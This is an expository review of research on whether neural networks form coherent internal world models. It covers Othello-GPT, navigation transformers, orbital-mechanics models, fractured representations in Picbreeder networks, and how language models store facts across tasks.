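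All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and the method did worst on the two largest vision transformers in the comparison. It favored the first set of weights for both, but that set did better on only four of the nine collections for one model and one of the nine for the other.

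## Whether accurate predictions rest on one coherent world model

A program can predict almost every next step correctly without any information about the system it is predicting. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, very few positions include a full column, so a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of possible positions.

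Real tasks have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because many different situations allow the same next step and a network can confuse them without making a visible mistake. A *world model* is a set of internal variables that track the state of a system and that the network uses to predict the system's behavior. Researchers have looked for world models in networks that play Othello, give directions in Manhattan and predict the motion of planets, because in each case they know the true state exactly.

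### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. This can happen to the same disc many times, so a list of past moves does not directly give its current color.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from lists of moves in Othello games. It was never shown a board or the rules, yet the moves it predicted were nearly always legal. Freeborn notes that this held even when large parts of the tree of possible games were missing from the training data, so the network could not simply have been recalling games.

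Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only about 2% of squares. They failed on a network with random weights, so their accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, did poorly.

The linear probes were looking for the wrong variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

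c = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t equals this product in all four cases, so a linear probe for color can fail even if the activations encode m and t perfectly. A linear probe for m succeeds in that situation.

### Decoding and causal use

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. For example, a probe might read a patient's age from the activations of a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays, even if age does not affect the network's diagnosis.

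To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes accordingly. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, while leaving the list of moves as it was. The network's predictions shifted toward moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, which could not have appeared in the training data. The procedure became simpler once researchers knew about "mine" and "yours". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how adding a vector to the activations is enough to change the board and, with it, the predicted moves.

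*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) compares the internal representations of several language models trained on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and presents the results as more direct evidence that networks can learn the board.

Interventions show that the network's choice of next move depends on its internal representation of the board, but they don't show how the network computes that representation or whether it would use it for a different task.

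A network trained on Othello seems to work out the board with a patchwork of narrow rules. A 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, cited in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the network relies on a bag of heuristics, as language models seem to do in arithmetic. One such rule might be that a disc in a corner belongs to whoever played there, because nobody can flip a corner disc. This rule is always right, but it doesn't help with the other 60 squares.

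A transformer may have to rely on some shortcuts. In Othello, each move flips discs on the board left by the previous move, so replaying a game can take about 60 sequential steps, while a transformer has only one sequential stage per layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe could read the board even from an Othello network with one layer, which is too shallow to have replayed the game move by move.

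The heuristics are therefore compatible with the intervention results. Othello-GPT can use one internal board to choose all its moves and still fill in the squares by unrelated rules. The network would then use its world model as a unified whole but compute it in a fractured way. We should expect it to get unusual boards wrong when the rules don't cover them, and to choose its move based on the wrong board.

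The internal board may also be only as accurate as the next move requires. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the true board. This is compatible with the success of the original probes, because a probe can read most squares correctly and still get most boards partly wrong. If it misreads 2% of squares and the errors are independent, it gets only about 27% of boards entirely right.

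### Two tests for a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan, using the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north, east, east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, all three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

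The researchers tested whether the networks had a coherent map by comparing which continuations a network accepts after different sequences. A bus ticket good for two rides is a simple example. The ticket has three states: two rides left, one left and none left. Each day its owner either rides (R) or waits (W). She can always wait, but she can ride only if a ride is left.

Suppose a network has not learned to count rides, and instead allows a ride unless the last two days were both rides. Suppose also that people wait on most days, so the network's most likely next step is always W. If researchers check only whether that step is possible, the network gets a perfect score. Two other tests expose the mistake:

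- *Sequence compression* tests whether sequences that lead to the same state allow the same continuations. WR and RW both leave one ride, so the owner can't ride on both of the next two days in either case. The network correctly rejects RR after WR but accepts it after RW.
- *Sequence distinction* tests whether the network can tell apart sequences that lead to different states. WW leaves two rides and RW leaves one, so RR is possible only after WW. The network accepts it after both.

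Both tests need to cover the next two days to distinguish having one ride left from having two, because the owner has the same options tomorrow in either case.

In Manhattan, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. Vafa, Chen and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every step in it a probability above 1%. They reported two scores for distinction. To compute *recall*, they took the shortest continuations that really separate two states and measured the share that the network also treats as separating them. *Precision* is the share of the network's separations that are real. The location probe in the table is linear and reads the current intersection from the last layer.

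| Training routes | Valid next step | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on all three new measures. The network trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 on compression, so it did not treat two routes to the same place as equivalent, even though a probe could usually recover the current location from its activations.

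The compression test is strict. A pair of sequences fails if the network accepts even one continuation after one sequence but rejects it after the other. A step with a probability of 1.1% after one sequence and 0.9% after the other is enough to fail the pair. The score of 0.50 for random walks may therefore partly reflect harmless differences.

### False streets and detours

The researchers also reconstructed a street map from each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map included many impossible streets. Some were labeled "northwest" but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below.

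A network with a correct map might produce such routes if it occasionally wrote down the wrong direction. To check this, Vafa, Chen and colleagues randomly mislabeled directions in correct routes, at the same error rate as the network. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were probably not random slips.

An incoherent map matters most when a driver has to leave the planned route. In another experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen direction with a random valid one and let it continue. When each step had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%.

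About a third of the routes failed in the first drop. The network's training sequences averaged about 41 tokens, and if the test routes were of similar length, only about a third of them would have included a detour. In that case, one detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

The navigation model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the chance of a detour was 50%, and 74% of the time when it was 75%. A model can therefore be quite robust without being fully coherent. MIT's news article about the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, overstates the effect of detours when it reports that they made all the navigation models fail.

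The three networks also differed in size and amount of training data. The one trained on random walks had 1.5 billion parameters and 4.7 billion training tokens, compared with 89 million parameters and 120 million tokens for the one trained on shortest routes. But these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap in performance. The network trained with altered street lengths also had 1.5 billion parameters, with 1.7 billion training tokens, yet it did about as badly as the one trained on shortest routes.

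The results for Othello were similar. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested two networks, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both did well on legal moves and board probes, but only the synthetic one did well on compression and distinction. It also played almost perfectly after the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while the championship network failed immediately. In the MIT article, Vafa explains that random players make all sorts of moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid. A network trained on championship games may therefore learn less about how the game works.

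The researchers also gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but scored only 0.21 on compression because it often judged the same new statement differently after two equivalent sets of clues. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer reasoning models can list the possible seatings before answering, so this score doesn't show what they can do.

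### Testing what a network assumes

In the 2025 study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested networks on new tasks instead of longer sequences. Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, measures a network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some answers when the data allow several. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's activations. The researchers create a small dataset in which the answers depend only on the true state, train the network further on it (*fine-tuning*), and examine its answers to other inputs. They repeat this with many datasets.

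For a game such as Othello, they give every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. If the network thinks in terms of boards, two lists of moves that produce the same board should get the same answer. This leads to two measures, for inputs x and x′:

respecting state = P(same answer for x and x′ | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer for x and x′ | different states)

With scores rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning to predict moves had not increased the network's tendency to use the state of the board.

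But this is a harsh test, because each dataset had only 100 examples and the labels had no meaning. When the researchers trained the same networks to identify which color had more discs, the one that had learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time and the other only 75%. Learning to predict moves had clearly taught the network something useful about the board. The low scores show that it doesn't automatically rely on the board, but it could still have a model of it.

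### Five laws of gravity

The researchers' main example was planetary motion. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which should be easy for a network that already uses Newton's laws. Its force predictions were poor, even with some of the true forces for our own solar system as examples.

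They next fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of other solar systems. They then applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of predictions, which they called galaxies. In the table, r is the distance between the planet and its sun, and m₁ and m₂ are their masses.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
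|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. The formulas for galaxies 2 and 5 can't vary by a factor of two, because cos(cos(x)) always lies between 0.54 and 1. Under the true law, tripling the distance reduces the force to a ninth.

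To check the method, Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave the same examples to a simple program that used the true positions, velocities and masses and predicted each force from the two most similar cases. Symbolic regression found Newton's law in that program's predictions for all five samples, so the examples and the search were good enough to find the law when the predictions followed it.

The experiment is good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law, but not for the researchers' conclusion that it behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so the formulas could differ because no short formula fits its answers and the search fitted accidental features of each sample.

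They also gave a smaller version of the task to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt described a planet's orbit and included ten values of the force, but did not call them forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other values were poor. These models can state Newton's law when asked, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. The test is too small, and the models too old, to show how current models would do.

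### How much credit a built-in ellipse deserves

One way to make a network use the right law is to build part of that law into the network. Freeborn did this with Kepler's ellipse in one of his two models of Mars. The data for both models include 12 of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars at opposition, when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, and 10 others of the kind Kepler used for triangulation.

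The model without the ellipse fits one curve to Mars's longitude in the sky over time and another to its latitude. According to Freeborn, it reproduces the observations and captures some real regularities, including the times when Mars seems to move backward. It's hard to be sure how much of this comes from the data, because oppositions are about 780 days apart and the curves have to cross long gaps with few observations. Nothing in the model corresponds to an orbit, so it can't give an eccentricity.

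The other model assumes that both planets orbit the Sun, that Mars follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that a line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times. It uses the orbit found in training to calculate the positions of both planets and then the direction from Earth to Mars. That orbit's eccentricity of 0.096 and period of 687.05 days are close to the modern values.

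It seems fair to credit the learned part only with results that could have come out differently. The model did learn from the data that the orbit isn't circular, because the eccentricity could have been zero, which would have made the ellipse a circle. But it could not have learned that the orbit is an ellipse, because it would have returned the best-fitting ellipse even for data from an egg-shaped orbit.

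The period is a mixture of the two. If both planets go around the Sun, the period P of Mars follows from the length of Earth's year and the average time between oppositions:

1/P = 1/365.25 − 1/780

This gives 687 days. The 780-day figure comes from observation, and we convert it to an orbital period by assuming that the planets orbit the Sun.

Freeborn points out that Kepler also searched within a limited range of curves, so a model can rely on assumptions and still understand. This is true, but Kepler himself chose to abandon the old combinations of circles, whereas Freeborn made that choice for the network. The result supports the claim that the network can find the right orbit if it is given the right family of orbits.

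### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked whether much weaker assumptions would be enough. They argue that the transformer in the 2025 study failed partly because of how its data was encoded. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighboring bins are as unrelated as those for distant bins, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the published network had learned this only roughly. The best linear probe explained about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and points on a circular orbit fell into four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network was unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

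In smaller experiments, they found that the unexplained share of the variation depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Keeping the same accuracy with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. At larger scales, though, adding data helped much less.

They solved this by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors grew as the network predicted one position after another, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to handle imperfect inputs. It then predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with bins.

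It still didn't become Newtonian until the researchers also limited how much of the past it could see. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the properties of the ellipse:

| Positions the network could see | Force | Properties of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |
| 2 | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |

With a long history, a network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. With only two positions, it has too little information to do this reliably. But two are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

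r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration a due to gravity. A network given two positions needs to compute only the last term.

The 2025 study treated the lack of Newton's law as a sign of piecemeal heuristics, but if Liu and colleagues are right, a network that doesn't use the law may still have a unified model. An ellipse compactly describes every orbit in their data, although, unlike Newton's law, it would fail if another large planet disturbed the orbit. However, the ellipses appeared in networks with a different design, so they don't show that the original network also modeled orbits as ellipses.

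The Newtonian result depends on a simplification. Every sun in Liu and colleagues' data has the same mass, so a planet's position alone determines its acceleration. In the 2025 study, the suns had between 0.5 and 5 times our sun's mass. Two positions then give the planet's location and velocity but not the strength of the pull, so a network would need at least a third position to work out the mass and predict the next position accurately.

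The probes also show only that the force is present in the activations. Liu and colleagues did not alter its representation to see whether the predicted orbit changed, as researchers had done with the board in Othello-GPT. They did not fine-tune the network on a new task either, which is the test the original network had failed. They suggest that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but present this as speculation.

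The networks with longer histories predicted familiar orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two positions. A developer who picked the network most accurate on these orbits would therefore get one that had learned ellipses, even if she wanted one that had learned the force.

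## When one concept is represented in several separate ways

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ in how easily they could learn something new. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared such a pair and proposed that ordinary training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is *fractured* if the network splits one concept into separate copies and uses each in a different context. It is *entangled* if parts that should be independent affect each other, which is close to what Freeborn calls representational fragmentation. For example, a network that counted bricks and apples by two unconnected mechanisms would have a fractured representation of counting. If an image generator couldn't change a person's hair color without changing the trees in the background,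 its representations of hair and trees would be entangled.

The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network represents each concept once and keeps unrelated concepts apart. Kumar and colleagues compare this to well-organized software, where a programmer writes each function once and reuses it instead of pasting slightly different copies into many files.

The difference can be invisible in the output. Suppose the brightness of a picture should be |x|, where x is the horizontal position and the middle is 0. One network computes |x| in a single unit and multiplies it by a weight of 1. Another computes the two sides separately:

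1 × ReLU(x) + 1 × ReLU(−x)

The two pictures are identical. But if one weight changes from 1 to 2, the first network's picture becomes twice as bright on both sides. In the second network's picture, the brightness at x = 0.5 rises to 1 while the brightness at x = −0.5 stays at 0.5, so the picture is no longer symmetric.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center, and returns a color. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which shows everything the network does. Each hidden unit also has one activation per pixel, so researchers can display its activations as a picture too. Nobody could do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

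One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user looked at 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made the next generation by randomly altering the parents' networks. The networks started small and occasionally gained units and connections. Users didn't have to aim for any particular picture. They could publish a picture for others to continue from, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

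To make the other network, the researchers rewrote the evolved one as an ordinary layered network that computes the same function. They replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked the same as the original. The architecture can represent the evolved solution, so any difference between the two networks is due to how they got their weights.

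In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. Different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and its other units copy these from layer to layer. The trained network has many more patterns, most of them irregular and finely detailed. None of its 12 hidden layers represents the two sides as symmetric, and the symmetry appears only in the finished picture.

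The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the skull and broke its symmetry. Similarly, when the picture was an apple, one weight in the evolved network swung the stem from side to side, while weights in the trained network often changed the stem, body and color together. The published examples are the best from each network, but Kumar and colleagues also released the results for every weight.

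### How far the comparison reaches

A network's units are only one way to divide up its activations, so the network trained to draw the skull might look orderly along other directions. To check this, Kumar and colleagues examined the directions in which the activations varied most, and also changed all the weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganized, while the evolved one still varied sensibly. Plain ReLU networks trained on the same pictures were fractured too, so Picbreeder's unusual mixture of activation functions was not the cause.

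A more serious objection is that drawing one picture is a toy task. Kumar and colleagues agree, but treat the picture as a small-scale version of everything a large model can do. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a single picture of a skull contains no evidence that a mouth can open while the eyes stay the same, whereas a large set of faces would contain plenty. The researchers suggest training a network on two, four, eight or more skulls to see whether it eventually unifies them, but leave that to later work. They also reply that the evolved network separated the mouth from the eyes without such examples.

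But the people using Picbreeder had seen many faces. Kumar and colleagues accept that users probably favored symmetric pictures, since people find regularity attractive. Some of the structure in the evolved skull may therefore come from human taste.

The comparison also favors evolution because the researchers tested the networks by varying their weights. Picbreeder made new pictures by randomly changing networks, so a network that such changes usually ruined would have produced few offspring worth choosing. Users were therefore indirectly selecting networks that vary sensibly when a weight changes, while gradient descent does not select for this.

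The two networks also had very different histories. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, and something like a face appeared before anything like a skull. Later networks inherited both. Kumar and colleagues treat this difference as part of the explanation rather than as a flaw in the comparison. They suspect that the order of learning matters in language models too. A model trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time may develop separate arithmetic tricks for calculus, because its general arithmetic isn't yet good enough to reuse. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

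"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" cites a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley as evidence that evolution alone doesn't explain Picbreeder's tidy networks. Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without human users, and it produced much larger networks than the originals. But the experiment removed the people and introduced a target at the same time, so it can't show which change made the networks larger.

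For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer only examples of behavior. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's hand with one. The researchers tried each prompt only about three times, and all the models are now old.

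Kumar and colleagues argue that a newer model's success wouldn't prove that the fracture had gone, because the network trained to draw the skull also produces a perfect image despite its fractured internals. They are right, but if failures count as evidence for the hypothesis and successes don't count against it, behavior alone can't refute it. The case that large models are fractured therefore depends on evidence about their internal representations.

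### Training a network to have regular patterns

Two of the researchers behind the hypothesis, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have since worked on a possible remedy that keeps gradient descent. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train the main network alongside a small helper network called a *unified factored organizer*, or UFO. The organizer compresses the main network's activations into a few numbers, between two and four in their experiments, and then tries to reconstruct the original activations from those numbers. It can do this more accurately when the activations follow a regular pattern. The main network minimizes

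L = L_task + λ L_reconstruction

so it has to do its task while producing activations that the organizer can reconstruct. The researchers rescale the activations first, because otherwise the main network could lower the reconstruction error just by making them smaller.

The organizer also learns during training. If it learned to reconstruct every activation, it would adapt to the irregular ones, and the main network would no longer have to change them. Sheppard and colleagues therefore update it only on the activations it already reconstructs best.

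They tested the method on a Picbreeder butterfly. In successful runs, the hidden units were visibly more symmetric than those of an ordinarily trained network, though the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The results weren't consistent, and the random starting weights could affect how regular the units became. One successful network contained many redundant units with similar, regular patterns, so it was more regular but not unified in the sense Kumar and colleagues had in mind.

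The other test has a clearer measure of success. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, as in Power and colleagues' best-known run, and counted the steps until it got at least 99% of the held-out problems right. The organizer could compress either the hidden units' activations or the attention weights, which determine how much the transformer draws on each earlier token. It could take either a whole layer's values for one problem or a single component's values across many problems. The table gives the median step count from eight runs.

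| What the organizer compressed | Steps with weight decay | Steps without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no organizer) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Hidden units, layer by layer | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| Hidden units, one at a time | 48,000 | only one run succeeded |
| Attention, layer by layer | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| Attention, one weight at a time | 8,000 | 11,000 |

With weight decay, the fastest version generalized in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Without weight decay, it took less than a hundredth of the usual number, but two of its eight runs never generalized. All eight runs with neither weight decay nor an organizer eventually generalized, as Power and colleagues' network had.

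These figures include only the main network's steps, not the organizer's extra computation. Some of the gain also doesn't depend on the organizer learning anything. With weight decay, an organizer with fixed random weights reduced the median to 33,000 steps when it compressed attention layer by layer. Its narrow bottleneck may be enough to push the network toward treating different problems alike. Generalizing sooner doesn't show that the finished network is more unified than one that took longer, since both solve nearly all the problems.

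Sheppard and colleagues have not yet applied the method to large models. They think the evidence on fracture in language models is mixed. Researchers have found orderly structures in the activations for counting, days of the week and colors, which suggests that the models represent those topics well. Sheppard and colleagues propose that a model's representations may be close to unified where it has plenty of training data and fractured where it has little.

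### One fact, different parts for different questions

A database stores a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" once and uses that entry to answer every question about the fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether language models do the same. They asked about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments, testing each fact in several formats, which they call tasks, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true-or-false judgments.

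If all tasks drew on one store of facts, a fact that becomes available for one task during training should become available for every other task the model can already do. Elhelo and colleagues checked this at 105 points in the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the fact was not yet available for another task the model could already do. For a version with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%.

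Some of these failures have a simpler explanation than separate storage. Recognizing an answer requires less knowledge than producing it, a view Elhelo and colleagues share. A person may recognize the right capital in a list of four without being able to recall it unprompted. Similarly, when the model had learned a fact for a recognition task, such as multiple choice, the fact was available for other tasks only 3% to 42% of the time, excluding true-or-false judgments. When the model had learned to produce the answer, the range was 40% to 90%. But many failures remained even then, and this explanation doesn't cover them.

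The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible for each combination of fact and task. They used four models released in 2024, two from the OLMo 2 family and two from Google's Gemma 2, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each combination, they trained a *mask*, a list of on-off settings for the model's neurons and attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens). The training favored small sets of components that met three conditions:

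- They are *necessary*, so switching them off makes the model lose that fact on that task.
- They are *sufficient*, so if the subject's name is missing from the question, copying in these components' activations from the complete question restores the answer.
- They are *specific*, so neither intervention has much effect on the same fact in other tasks, or on other facts in the same task.

For official languages in the smallest OLMo model, switching off the selected components reduced accuracy on the intended combination by 29% to 89%, depending on the task, and affected other combinations by at most 8%. Copying the activations recovered between 69% and about 100% of the accuracy lost by removing the subject's name. The researchers had required the masks for different tasks to use different components, but the masks still hardly overlapped when they dropped this requirement.

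The components can't just be general machinery for a format such as multiple-choice questions, because other facts in the same format survived. However, the training penalized any mask that included components shared between tasks. The model could therefore also have a shared store of the fact, separate from the components the training found, that each task reaches by its own route. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that the selected components may not contain the whole fact.

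To compare tasks, they calculated an *entanglement score*:

Ent = ⅓ [(1 − drop on the target) + change in other facts on the same task + change in the same fact on other tasks]

The score is 0 if switching off the components removes the target completely and affects nothing else. Tasks in which the model recognizes an answer averaged 0.21, and those in which it produces one averaged 0.11. True-or-false judgments were the most entangled, at 0.25.

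A high score is hard to interpret because it can have opposite causes. If switching off the components erased the fact from every task and left all other facts alone, the score would be (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33. If switching them off had no effect, the score would be (1 + 0 + 0)/3, which is also 0.33. In the first case, the fact would have a perfectly unified store, so "entangled" here doesn't mean what Kumar and colleagues mean by it. A low score is therefore the clearer sign of separate storage.

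Reasoning before answering seems to make separate storage less of a problem. In a test on landmarks with Gemma 2, switching off a task's own components reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging components from another task reduced accuracy by at most 8% in direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. The model apparently uses several of its separate routes to a fact when it writes out its reasoning. Models that reason first may therefore answer consistently even if they store facts separately.

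### Three digits and three fingers

A picture of the digit 3 and a photograph of three raised fingers share almost nothing except the number. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether image models represent the number in the same way in both. They compared 46 models on ten changes, such as from two to three, from clean to dirty and from young to old. They call a set of images that look alike, such as handwritten digits, a "regime", and they wanted to find out whether a model relies on the same regularity in different regimes.

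The researchers paired each image of a two with a similar image of a three from the same set, and found the average direction from two to three in the space of the model's activations. They measured how closely each pair's direction matched the average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. They did this within each set, leaving the tested pair out of the average, and also used the average direction from one set to predict the differences in another.

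The *fragmentation score* is the share of pairs of sets in which the direction taken from one set does no better than chance on the other. Chance means how well the direction matches the differences between randomly chosen images. Numbers have four sets (digits, fingers, dots and rendered spheres), and testing each set's direction on the other three makes 12 pairs. One image classifier trained on labeled pictures had a clear direction from two to three within every set, but these directions failed in 8 of the 12 pairs, for a score of 0.67. A CLIP model, trained to match images to captions, scored 0. For clean and dirty, the classifier scored 0.92 and CLIP 0.08.

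The table gives the share of tests, over all 46 models, in which the direction did better than chance.

| Change | Within one set | From one set to another |
|---|---|---|
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Directions transferred best where the visible signs of a concept stayed the same. A horse has much the same shape in a sketch as in a photograph, and old faces and old hands both have wrinkles, but a dirty carpet and a dirty swimming pool have less in common.

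A model can score 0 without having one shared direction. In the CLIP model, the match was between 0.51 and 0.74 within each set of number images, but only 0.08 to 0.29 between different sets. The score was 0 because all of these values were above chance, but most of the direction was still particular to each set. The score also depends on the number of images, because a larger sample can make a weaker match statistically detectable.

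Even so, the study is evidence that fragmentation is not inevitable. For all ten changes, models with stronger directions within each set also tended to have directions that matched better across sets. In those models, a direction learned from one set was better at classifying images from another. CLIP's captions may help, because the word "three" can describe both fingers and dots. But the 46 models differ in many ways, and Sonthalia and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

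### Whether a change in one place reaches the others

Separate copies of a concept should matter most when the network has to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network with one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. If it learns a better method of arithmetic in calculus, its arithmetic in physics won't improve. Researchers can look for fracture by changing one thing in a model and measuring what else changes with it.

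In the *reversal curse*, learning a fact in one direction doesn't carry over to the other. Elhelo and colleagues cite Berglund and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to infer that B is A. For example, a model that has read that Anna Holt is the mayor of Westby might complete "Anna Holt is the mayor of" but be unable to name the mayor of Westby.

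A simple explanation is that models are usually trained to predict each token from the ones before it. The sentence about Anna Holt trains the model to produce "Westby" after her name, but not her name after "Westby". The loss doesn't require the model to store the relation in a form that works both ways. This is a milder fault than storing the fact twice, because the second route is missing.

Berglund and colleagues' result predates the models of 2026, and ordinary questions would be a poor test of whether newer models still have the problem. Training text states many well-known facts in both directions, so a model can answer both questions without being able to reverse a fact. A fair test needs new facts that the model was trained on in only one direction. It should also separate direct answers from answers after reasoning, since a model that first writes down what it has learned about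 Westby may produce Anna Holt's name and then use it.

Several methods edit a fact by changing a model's weights, for instance so that it says a company's headquarters are in Rome instead of Paris. The edit should have *ripple effects*, so that the model also says the headquarters are in Italy. Elhelo and colleagues cite Cohen and colleagues (2024), who found that edits often failed to carry over to related questions like this. The results of Elhelo and colleagues also suggest that an edit aimed at one format may leave the old answer in place for others, or leave it recoverable through reasoning.

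Failed ripple effects are weaker evidence of fracture than they may seem. An editing method changes whichever weights most easily produce the new answer, and those weights may carry the fact to the output rather than store it. The edit could then fail to change related answers even if the model stores the fact in only one place.

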